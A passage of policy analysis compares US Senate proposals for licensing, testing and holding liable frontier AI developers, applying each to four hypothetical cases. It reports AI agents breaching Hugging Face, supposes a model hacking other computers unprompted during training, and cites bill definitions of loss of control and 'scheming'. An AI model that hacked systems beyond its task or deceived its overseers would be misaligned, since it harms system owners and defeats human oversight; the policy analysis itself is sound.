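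A catalog of past incidents would help in drafting rules for biased hiring software or deepfakes, which have left a long record. It would help much less with a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, because a regulator would have to prevent the first case. Drafting those rules would require predictions about what a model could do, and Amodei had told the subcommittee in July that the methods for making such predictions were immature.

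### The four cases under the framework

The senators give GPT-4 as an example of a model that would require a license, so the developer of the **Case A** model would need one. Biden's order would not have covered that model. GPT-4 had been on the market for six months when the senators published the framework, which has no transition rule. A bill would have had to specify whether OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 while it applied for a license.

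The developer of the hiring tool in **Case B** would need a license if hiring is a high-risk situation. The senators would probably have considered it one, since they singled out "adverse decisions" for notice and human review, and rejecting an applicant is an adverse decision. Even if the developer needed no license, an applicant would learn that software had ranked her, could ask for human review, and could sue over discrimination.

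The developer of the **Case C** model, which could help a user make a biological weapon, would also need a license and have to test the model before release. If the tests revealed the danger, it is unclear whether the oversight body could refuse the license. Export limits might keep the model out of hostile countries, but they would not stop someone inside the United States from using it.

The framework handles **Case D**, the model that breaks into other computers unprompted, better than one might expect, given that its single page never mentions loss of control. The duty falls on companies "developing" models, so it could apply while a model was still in training. Testing before deployment might come too late, since the break-in could happen during the tests. But the developer would have to run an incident-reporting program, which a bill could have extended to accidents inside the laboratory.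 The owner of the computers might also be able to sue.

### The bills that followed

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, and Quartz wrote that he hoped to pass legislation by then. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress.

Blumenthal and Hawley already had one AI bill pending when they released the framework. On June 14, 2023, three months earlier, they had introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have done what one clause of the framework later recommended. Its text, only a few lines long, appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act* (2023). The bill would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defense against civil claims or criminal charges over conduct that involved their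 own use or provision of generative AI, but they would have kept the section's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. It would not have created a new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have had to show that the company had broken some other law.

On December 11, 2023, the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, joined a coalition letter warning that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation." Two days later, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023), and the bill died when that Congress ended. One objection is very little evidence of how a vote would have gone, but Hawley did face opposition in his own party even on a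 short bill that created no agency.

In the next Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal took up other pieces of the framework in separate bills, none of which would license frontier developers. In July 2025 they proposed a right to sue over the misuse of personal data. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* presents this right alongside a ban on training AI on copyrighted work without permission. Hawley also joined Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human, has gone furthest. The Office of Senator Hawley reports that it passed in committee unanimously.

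### S. 2938: a compulsory test without a pass mark

The two senators came closest to a license on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which already handles classified work at the national laboratories. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, whereas Altman had wanted an agency to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved.

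The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, and they begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Developers must take part in the program and give the secretary whatever is requested, which can include the code, the training data and the model's parameters. Nobody may deploy a covered system, which includes publishing an open model, without meeting both duties. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. A year of violation would cost at least $365 million, which would ruin a small developer but might be bearable for the largest companies.

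Under S. 2938, the department would test a system and give the developer a formal report on its risks. A developer that had cooperated could then deploy the system whatever the report found, because the government would have no power to refuse permission on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The bill would therefore not create a license in the sense of a permission that depends on the test result, although some descriptions make it sound like one. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes developers submitting their models for government testing before they can put them on the market. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill in much the same way.

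In practice, the department might be able to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test and provides no certificate that a developer has met its obligations. A secretary who disliked a model could keep requesting material, or could argue that a developer has not participated until the testing is over. The developer would answer that the bill requires the department to "offer" tests and that the developer had accepted the offer. A court would have to decide. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would avoid this dispute by setting a time limit on testing.

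S. 2938 includes licensing only as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The plan would also cover whether the work needed a new agency. The department would separately develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2023 the senators had wanted testing to be one condition of a license, but now they wanted to test first to find out what a license should require. That is a reasonable response to the gaps in the framework, though it delays any license until Congress passes a second law.

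The remit also shifted toward extreme risks. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators. The list still includes damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, but it omits deepfakes and children. Loss of control is defined very broadly, as any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," even if it causes no harm. A chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100 would technically qualify.

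Of the four cases, S. 2938 would not cover the GPT-4-class model or the hiring tool, since both fall below 10^26 operations. The Case C developer would have to submit to testing for weaponization and could then release the model. Case D fits the definition of loss of control almost exactly, and the developer's duties would already apply during training. But S. 2938 omits the framework's incident-reporting program, so a developer whose model broke into another company's computers during a test would have to tell the department only if asked. The ban on deployment would not affect a model that had never been released.

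Something like Case D happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Hawley opened an investigation, and in September he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on S. 2938. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes them as arguing that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. The incident was a strong argument for government testing of some kind, but S. 2938 as written would not have required OpenAI to report it.

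### Hawley's turn to liability

On September 30, 2026, two weeks after the letter became public, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He promoted a different remedy there, arguing that companies should pay when they recklessly make a product that does serious damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal used the same hearing to urge support for S. 2938. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Hawley said "No to them writing the regulations" as he attacked proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules.

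This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Hawley was still the lead sponsor of S. 2938, and he had preferred lawsuits to agencies since the first hearing in May 2023.

On October 1, 2026, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires proof that someone acted intentionally or knowingly. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that this leaves a gap, because if an agent breaks into a server as the quickest way to finish its task, the company running it may not have known.

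The new bill would replace that intent requirement with two lower standards. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage; a developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it was careful.

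The bill would not tell developers which safeguards are reasonable, so judges and juries would have to decide case by case. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an oversight body to supervise these safeguards before anything went wrong. A court would assess them after an actual break-in and would not have to predict one. The bill is also much narrower than the framework. It would help with Case D but would do nothing about a biological weapon or a biased hiring tool, because neither involves hacking.

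The US and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block developers and operators that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense. Such lawsuits can have an effect similar to licensing. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI under existing law, and Dickinson Wright reports that he wants a court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails." If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need an outsider's approval before building its next model, which is more than the 2023 framework clearly required.

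## The bills for a digital platform commission

Two days after Altman's testimony in May 2023, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill to create a general regulator for digital platforms. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced another in July. Unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, these were complete bills, with definitions, penalties and budgets. But the senators designed them mainly for companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, and fitted AI into that structure. Both regulators would have had few powers over the training of a frontier model, despite their wide powers over social networks.

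### The Bennet–Welch commission

Bennet had introduced an earlier version in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) defines that bill's term "algorithmic process" as a computation that determines how a platform presents information to its users, such as the order of search results. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) extends the term to making decisions and generating content. According to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023), the sponsors also expanded the definition of a digital platform to include online services offering "content primarily generated by ..." They added a finding that generative AI threatened to magnify the harms platforms were already doing. Even so, Welch told the press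 that the new agency would oversee social media companies.

The Federal Digital Platform Commission would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Its authorized budget would rise from $100 million in the first year to $500 million in the fifth. It would have jurisdiction over all digital platforms except small businesses, which the Small Business Administration would define, and news organizations. It could also decline to regulate whole classes of platform. Its responsibilities would range from competition and consumer protection to access to government services and a diversity of views. The last one listed is to ensure that platforms' algorithmic processes are "fair, transparent, and safe." The bill does not define "safe," and this provision is the closest it comes to addressing the dangers that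 Amodei and Russell described to the Senate that July.

Some rules would apply only to a "systemically important digital platform." The commission would have to give a platform this status if it met four conditions:

1. It is open to the public on one side.
2. It has significant engagement among its users, for example in groups or through shared posts.
3. It does business mainly across state or national borders.
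4. It has significant economic, social or political effects nationwide. The commission would define these by rule and could look at market power, the number of daily users, influence over the spread of news, or how far small businesses depend on the platform.

The test has no numerical threshold, so the commission would have a lot of discretion over the fourth condition. It would have much less over the second, which describes a social network.

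The revised bill would let the commission decide whether to impose audit and risk-assessment duties on these platforms, although the law firm Akin Gump described it as requiring certain platforms to conduct audits and public risk assessments. Within 180 days of the Senate confirming three commissioners, the commission would have to "determine whether" to write rules on these subjects. If it did, platforms would regularly publish assessments of how harmful content spread on their services and what they were doing about it, and outside auditors could check the assessments for accuracy. Separate rules could require audits and explanations of the algorithms themselves. An audit of an algorithm for "harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias" is useful for a news feed, but it is not designed to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

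An 18-member Code Council would propose more detailed standards, including some for transparency and accountability in algorithmic processes. Six members would represent platforms, with at least three from systemically important platforms or their associations. Six would come from public-interest groups, universities and similar backgrounds, and six would be technical experts. Once the commission started the process, the council would have 180 to 360 days to vote on a proposal. The public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment before the commission accepted, changed or rejected it. These steps add up to seven to fifteen months, and the commission would then have to go through ordinary federal rulemaking. The commission could also write rules without the council, which might be necessary for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

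Under the bill, a company could open a platform, or release a model on one, without a license from the commission. The word "licensee" appears once, in a clause about who receives copies of investigation reports, but the drafters seem to have taken that clause from the Communications Act of 1934, under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters. The bill relies on enforcement after the fact. The commission could order a company to stop a violation and fine it up to 15 percent of its previous year's global revenue for knowing violations. Injured people and state attorneys general could also sue. The commission might have tried to require licenses under its general power to make rules, but a company would have had a good argument in court that Congress would have mentioned something so important.

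### The Warren–Graham commission

The Warren–Graham bill includes a license. The Milken Institute, an economic think tank, called it the first proposed legislation to outline a licensing approach for dominant technology firms. Graham had pressed Altman on licensing in May, and the bill appeared ten weeks later. Very few of its 158 pages concern AI.

S. 2597 would create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission, also with five members serving five-year terms. The president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection the Bennet–Welch bill does not include. The bill would authorize $500 million a year from the start.

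The commission could enforce the competition rules alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and the privacy rules alongside the FTC. It would have the main responsibility among federal agencies for the rules on content moderation and national security, and for the license. Within 180 days, it would have to sign agreements with the other two agencies on how to cooperate. State attorneys general and private parties could also sue under most of these rules.

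Only the operator of a "dominant platform" would need a license. A platform would count as dominant only if it met both size tests in the table below and its owner was a "critical trading partner," meaning that the owner can cut businesses off from their customers or from a tool they need.

| Test | Owner is publicly traded | Owner is private |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the United States | 50 million people or 100,000 business users | 25 million people or 75,000 business users |
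| Size of the owner, or worldwide reach | US sales or market value above $550 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide | Assets or annual earnings above $30 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide |

The commission could raise these thresholds but not lower them below the figures in the bill, so it could not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

Under the bill, an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms "shall grant" a license to the operator of any platform the commission designates as dominant. The office would have no grounds for refusing an American company. A foreign applicant would go through a national security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and the office would have to refuse the license if the committee found a threat. For American companies, this would still count as a license because the government could revoke it, but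 it would not screen them or their products before they reached the public.

Every year the operator's chief executive, finance chief and security chief would jointly certify that the company was complying with the law. If they knowingly signed a false certificate, they could face a fine of up to $10 million and up to five years in prison.

To revoke a license, the office would have to petition the commission. The commission would consider whether the operator had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had addressed the causes, for example by dismissing the executive in charge. The operator would have up to 180 days to answer, and the commission would have another 180 days to decide. A revocation would take effect a year after the decision, or a year after any court case ended. If both used all their time, the operator could keep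 its license for about two years after the petition without going to court.

A company that lost its license would stop being a corporation under federal law and could not operate in the United States. A commission would probably hesitate to impose such an extreme penalty on a service that 50 million Americans use every month. The wording closely resembles Warren's 2018 bill, the Accountable Capitalism Act, which would have required very large corporations of all kinds to hold a revocable federal charter. The idea for this license therefore came from efforts to punish corporate misconduct rather than from the debate about testing AI models.

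The commission would have lesser, faster remedies. It could order a company to stop an illegal practice, fine it up to 15 percent of its parent company's annual revenue, or bar it from federal contracts.

The provisions that mention AI are modest. Within 60 days the commission would set up a 15-member advisory board to recommend rules on AI, and the board would dissolve after 180 days. The commission could require operators of dominant platforms to file a notice about AI processes they had made available to the public. This would be a form of registration, but operators could file the notice after release. Operators would also have to label posts written by software.

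The competition rules could have affected frontier AI much more. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Lenhart (2023), a former technology adviser in the House and at the White House, writes that Google might have to stop making apps built on its language model run faster on Android, and that it could not make customers buy a package of cloud services to use the model. Lenhart adds that the ban on conflicts of interest might force Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses. Frontier developers depend on those clouds for computing, so the bill might have changed who owned the machines that train frontier models, though it required no safety test of the models.

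### An AI laboratory without a large platform

In 2023 several of the leading AI developers were fairly small companies. OpenAI had one very popular product, and Anthropic opened its chatbot Claude to the American public only in July. Whether the two bills would have covered these companies depends on details of the bills' wording.

The Bennet–Welch bill defines a platform as an intermediary that facilitates interactions between users "and" between users and either sellers or the service itself. If "and" means that a platform must do both, a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not a platform. The sponsors evidently did not intend this. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) uses "or" in the same place, and the reference to algorithmically generated content would have little purpose if chatbots were exempt.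 A court would probably have had to settle the question. Even on the sponsors' reading, a laboratory with a few hundred employees might have been exempt as a small business, depending on how the Small Business Administration defined the term.

ChatGPT would almost certainly not have qualified as systemically important in 2023, because its users did not engage much with one another. The audit and risk-assessment rules would not have applied, then, to the product that prompted the Senate's hearings. The commission could still have written general rules for chatbots.

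The Warren–Graham bill fits chatbots better. Its definition of a platform mentions digital assistants and covers services that let users make queries that "access or display a large volume of information." Lenhart thought this part would probably include generative AI. But OpenAI on its own would have had difficulty meeting the bill's size test, because it was a private company with far less than $30 billion in assets or earnings, and ChatGPT had far fewer than a billion users.

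The bill's definition of control might still have brought OpenAI in. A company controls another if it has a right to at least 25 percent of the other's profits. According to press reports in early 2023, Microsoft was entitled to three-quarters of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment. If those reports were right, the bill would have treated ChatGPT as belonging to Microsoft, a publicly traded company worth over $2 trillion, and ChatGPT would have qualified with either 50 million monthly users in the United States or 100,000 American business users. OpenAI did not publish either figure, so it is hard to be sure whether ChatGPT qualified. Anthropic, which had far fewer users and no investor reported to hold a quarter of it, would not have needed a license.

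A laboratory outside the licensing rules would still have had duties under the bill's privacy title, which applies to nearly any business, regardless of size, that handles personal data collected on a platform. That includes a chatbot company with user accounts. As Lenhart explains, smaller for-profit companies offering generative AI would have to follow these rules without needing a license, while the position of nonprofit developers is unclear. The most important rule is a duty of care, which would probably have done more about dangerous AI than the whole licensing title. It prohibits a company from designing or using algorithms in a way that causes or is likely to cause discrimination or physical, economic or reputational injury to a person.

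### The four cases under the two bills

For **Case A**, a general-purpose model of GPT-4's class, much would have depended on the product. Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in its search engine Bing in early 2023. Under the Warren–Graham bill, Microsoft might have needed a license because of Bing's size, while a startup offering an equally capable model would not. The commission would not have examined either company's model before release. Under the Bennet–Welch bill, the model would at most have been part of an ordinary digital platform.

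The Warren–Graham bill handles Case B, the biased hiring tool, quite well. Its duty of care forbids discrimination in employment decisions, and the tool's maker would be covered if it collected applicants' data through an online service. An applicant or the FTC could sue. The Bennet–Welch definition of an algorithmic process includes making a decision, so a large job site that ranked applicants could face rules about fairness, but a program an employer ran internally would probably not be a digital platform.

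Neither bill would have required anyone to test whether the model in **Case C** could help make biological weapons. The Bennet–Welch commission could have written a rule about it under its instruction to keep algorithms safe, if the developer offered the model through a platform. Under the Warren–Graham bill, releasing a model likely to help someone cause physical injury could have violated the duty of care, and the commission could have ordered the developer to stop. But the developer would have had no general duty to report its test results, so the commission might not have learned of the danger until somebody had used the model.

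In **Case D**, the model breaks into other companies' computers during training or testing, when it has no users and is not on any platform. The Bennet–Welch bill would very likely not apply. The Warren–Graham duty of care might apply if the laboratory already handled personal data through another product, because the break-in would cause economic injury. The owner of the computers could then sue. The laboratory would reply that Congress had put the duty in a title on privacy and did not mean it to cover hacking by an experimental model. The wording favors the owner because it forbids the harmful use of algorithms separately from the misuse of data, but the drafters do not seem to have considered this case.

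### The letters to Schumer

The sponsors also tried to persuade the Senate's leadership. Bennet had argued for a commission in a June floor speech, published as *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2023). On September 13, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI. Six days later, Bennet (2023) wrote to him that a new federal agency was now needed. Bennet compared his commission's powers to those of the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can investigate companies, write rules and impose penalties. He cited the FTC and the FDA as agencies that Congress had created because the economy had changed. He argued that an independent regulator could adapt its rules as the technology developed.

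All four sponsors signed a second letter on January 23, 2024. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) told Schumer that piecemeal regulation of technology had failed and that dividing oversight among several agencies would leave gaps for companies to exploit. They argued that Congress had responded to each new and risky industry by creating a specialized agency, citing the FDA, which they dated to 1906, the FCC in 1934, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958.

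The analogies are good evidence that Congress can create expert regulators, but weaker evidence for these bills. All three agencies can now refuse permission for a drug, a broadcaster or an aircraft design. The Bennet–Welch commission could not refuse permission, and the Warren–Graham office could refuse it only to foreigners. The history of drug regulation is also less encouraging than the letter implies. The 1906 law did not require anyone to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people.

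The senators warned Schumer that "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI and ignore the broader threats" from the industry. They worried that AI would make existing problems worse, especially for children and for competition. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control in either letter, nor did they say which of the two bills the Senate should pass, although only one would have created a license.

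The senators could reasonably answer that Congress had let social media grow for fifteen years without a regulator and should not repeat the mistake by looking only at the newest product. "This can't just be about AI," Bennet told a panel at the Brookings Institution on October 31, 2023. But the bills' breadth was a political disadvantage as well as a technical one, because a senator worried about dangerous models would also have had to vote on antitrust, privacy, content moderation and online advertising, each of which had its own opponents.

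### Duplication of the FTC

The FTC already acts against deceptive practices and unfair competition and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, so a new commission could duplicate much of their work. TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech*, an account of the Brookings panel, lists a lack of bipartisan support for a new agency as one of the obstacles to the Bennet–Welch bill.

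Bennet and Welch (2023) reply in their one-page summary, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, that the FTC and the Justice Department lack the expert staff and resources for sustained regulation. They add that both agencies cover the entire economy and have mostly acted after problems arose. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, supported them on the panel with a different argument. He had tried to regulate digital companies under a 1934 law and concluded that the existing agencies' statutes were out of date.

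A staff shortage at the FTC is a weak argument for a new commission, since Congress could give the FTC more money and would have to find staff for the new body too. Wheeler's argument is better, though Congress could also update the FTC's powers. The remaining argument is that a commission could focus on one industry, a benefit that is real but hard to measure.

The bills would have left much of the duplication in place. The Bennet–Welch commission and the other agencies would have had to consult each other on investigations of platforms. In merger cases, the FTC and the Justice Department could have relied on the commission's advice to reject a deal that broke no antitrust law. Under the Warren–Graham bill, Amazon could have faced action from the new commission, the FTC, the Justice Department, a state attorney general and other sellers if it favored its own products over theirs. The sponsors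 considered this overlap a strength. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023) highlights the "concurrent jurisdiction" near the top, and the American Economic Liberties Project, which endorsed the bill, praised it for giving the FTC and the Justice Department more authority.

Lenhart raised a separate problem with the Warren–Graham bill, which licenses companies based on their size. Many supporters of licensing would prefer to approve risky products in advance, such as software for hiring or facial recognition, regardless of who makes them. She was uneasy that the bill did not classify by risk, but she also saw an advantage in this, because a license that only the largest companies need does not keep new competitors out. She was undecided about licensing. She wrote that online services have so many uses that judging their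 risks would take expertise from across the government, which is a reason to doubt that any single commission could do it.

### Power over speech

A coalition raised concerns about free expression against Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill, and those concerns apply more strongly to a commission that supervises the platforms where people talk. Under the Bennet–Welch bill, up to three of five commissioners could belong to the president's party, and a majority could write rules requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce "harmful content," a term the bill does not define. The bill's findings list disinformation and hate speech among the harms of platforms, but people disagree sharply about what counts as either.

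Bennet and Welch responded to free-speech objections in the bill by including a finding that federal regulation can promote a diversity of viewpoints consistently with the First Amendment. They also made a "robust and competitive marketplace of ideas" one of the commission's purposes. Companies could appeal the commission's decisions to a federal court. These provisions would help a court strike down an abusive rule, but they would not stop a platform from quietly removing posts to stay on good terms with its regulator.

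Warren and Graham's bill would mostly regulate procedure. A dominant platform could choose its own content policy, but it would have to publish the policy, explain its decisions to remove or restrict posts, and let users appeal. A user who lost an appeal could complain to the commission that the platform had not followed the procedure. This leaves the company more freedom than a rule about harmful content would. Even so, the duty to explain each removal might have faced a challenge, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Beyond procedure, companies would have to reduce the risks of online bullying and of material promoting self-harm, and repeated violations could count toward losing the license. Because a company could lose its whole American business, it would have good reason to remove more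 than the law required.

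## The Romney–Reed proposals on extreme risks

Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wanted a regulator for four dangers, and only for models larger than any then known, whereas the sponsors of the platform bills wanted one regulator for most of what large technology companies do. On April 16, 2024, the four sent a three-page letter and a two-page framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group: Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. According to a press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, theirs was the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future models. Romney and his colleagues gave the public until May 17 to comment.

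The letter, which Senator Reed's office published, begins with disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and leaves them all to other legislation. The senators wanted any comprehensive law to also guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Their evidence is mostly warnings from officials and government scientists. For example, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory testified in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.

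The senators conceded that a determined person, especially an expert, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried about a single tool that would assemble it for someone without training. They also cited a writer who had got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb, but who thought its first answers were widely available anyway. In 2024, the case for the framework depended on how the technology would develop, and the senators set their threshold on that basis.

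### A threshold above every known model

The framework would cover a model only if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It is either a broadly capable, general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The second condition would exclude a very large model that only forecasts the weather, for example. The first would exclude nearly all specialist models in the dangerous fields, because the senators did not adopt the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order had set for models trained on biological sequences. A company could have used 10^25 operations, a hundred times the order's threshold, to train a model for designing viruses and remained outside the framework.

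Epoch AI has estimated the training of several well-known models, which makes it possible to compare them with the general threshold.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

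The first model above the framework's threshold in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released ten months after the framework came out. Epoch AI explains that its figure for Grok 4 is very uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Still, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if that figure were five times too high.

With a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, an office designed for a handful of exceptional models would soon have had to handle a growing number of ordinary ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes one year to get from GPT-4's level to 10^26. If current trends continue, about 30 notable models will have passed the threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

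Some of the best models could fall below the framework's 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26, even though it was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5 might cross the threshold if a regulator also counted the experiments before the final run, because with those included it probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5. The framework does not specify which computing to count.

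Developers also learn to do more with less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised this problem in its comments on the framework. It cited research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. For a model that would have needed 10^26 operations at the start, this gives:

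operations needed after *m* months ≈ 10^26 × (1/2)^(*m*/8)

After 24 months the figure is an eighth of the original, or 1.25 × 10^25, which is less compute than was used to train GPT-4. MIRI therefore expected that the threshold would have to come down over time and wanted the regulator to be able to change it quickly. The senators agreed that the threshold should be reviewed regularly but did not say who could change it.

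### From the sale of chips to a tiered license

The framework would impose duties at three stages, starting with hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and verify who their customers are, especially foreign ones. The oversight body could then learn of a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

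At the training stage, a developer would notify the oversight body before starting a run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet cybersecurity standards to keep the model from being leaked or stolen. It might also have to report on these steps. This part of the framework is a form of registration because the developer would not need permission to train.

A frontier model's developer would undergo an evaluation and "obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release." The oversight body would also decide how widely the developer could share the model. It could license a low-risk model for open release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. This is more useful than a yes-or-no decision because a model that helps with virology may be valuable to a hospital but dangerous on a website that anyone can use anonymously. The senators did not explain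 what would happen to a model too dangerous even for vetted customers, though requiring a license implies that the regulator could refuse one.

The evaluators could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. If it did, they would have to license it even if they found that it discriminated against women or invented legal cases. This limit would protect developers from a regulator that kept raising new objections, and it would avoid most of the disputes over speech that the platform commissions would have caused.

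"Sufficient safeguards" are hardest to ensure when a model is released openly. Developers often make a model refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, or giving it additional training after the main run. MIRI warned that anyone with the model's parameters can quickly and cheaply undo this, and advised treating a model intended for open release as though it had no such training. The framework's tiers would work only if evaluators assessed what such a model could do with its refusals removed.

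CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* compares the framework with four other proposals and identifies the assumptions behind each. The senators assumed that developers can prevent a model from being leaked or stolen, although CSET notes that the necessary cybersecurity techniques are not fully developed. CSET also thinks a license must protect national security without being too hard for less established companies to get. The senators likewise wrote that new rules must not keep out new entrants. The threshold of 10^26 operations would have helped, since few newcomers can afford that much computing.

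### Four possible regulators

The senators gave a reason for each of the four oversight bodies they listed:

- **An interagency body** could draw on experts in several departments and keep those departments in touch with one another.
- **The Commerce Department** already contained NIST and the export-control bureau.
- **The Energy Department** had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
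- **A new agency** might be necessary because the risks do not fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction.

Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to include skilled AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists borrowed from other agencies, in fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security. Testing whether a model gives dangerous answers about a virus, for example, may take both an AI engineer's skill at getting the most out of the model and a biosecurity expert's ability to recognize a dangerous answer.

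### What changed in the December bill

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), specifies most of the mechanisms that were missing but weakens several of the framework's duties.

| | April framework | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
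| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Notice before training | Required | Not required |
| Release | Needs a license, with tiers | Developer tests and gives notice; office may prohibit release |
| Time limit for review | None given | 90 days |
| Penalties | None given | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| Changing the threshold | Regular review | Commerce secretary recommends changes; Congress decides |

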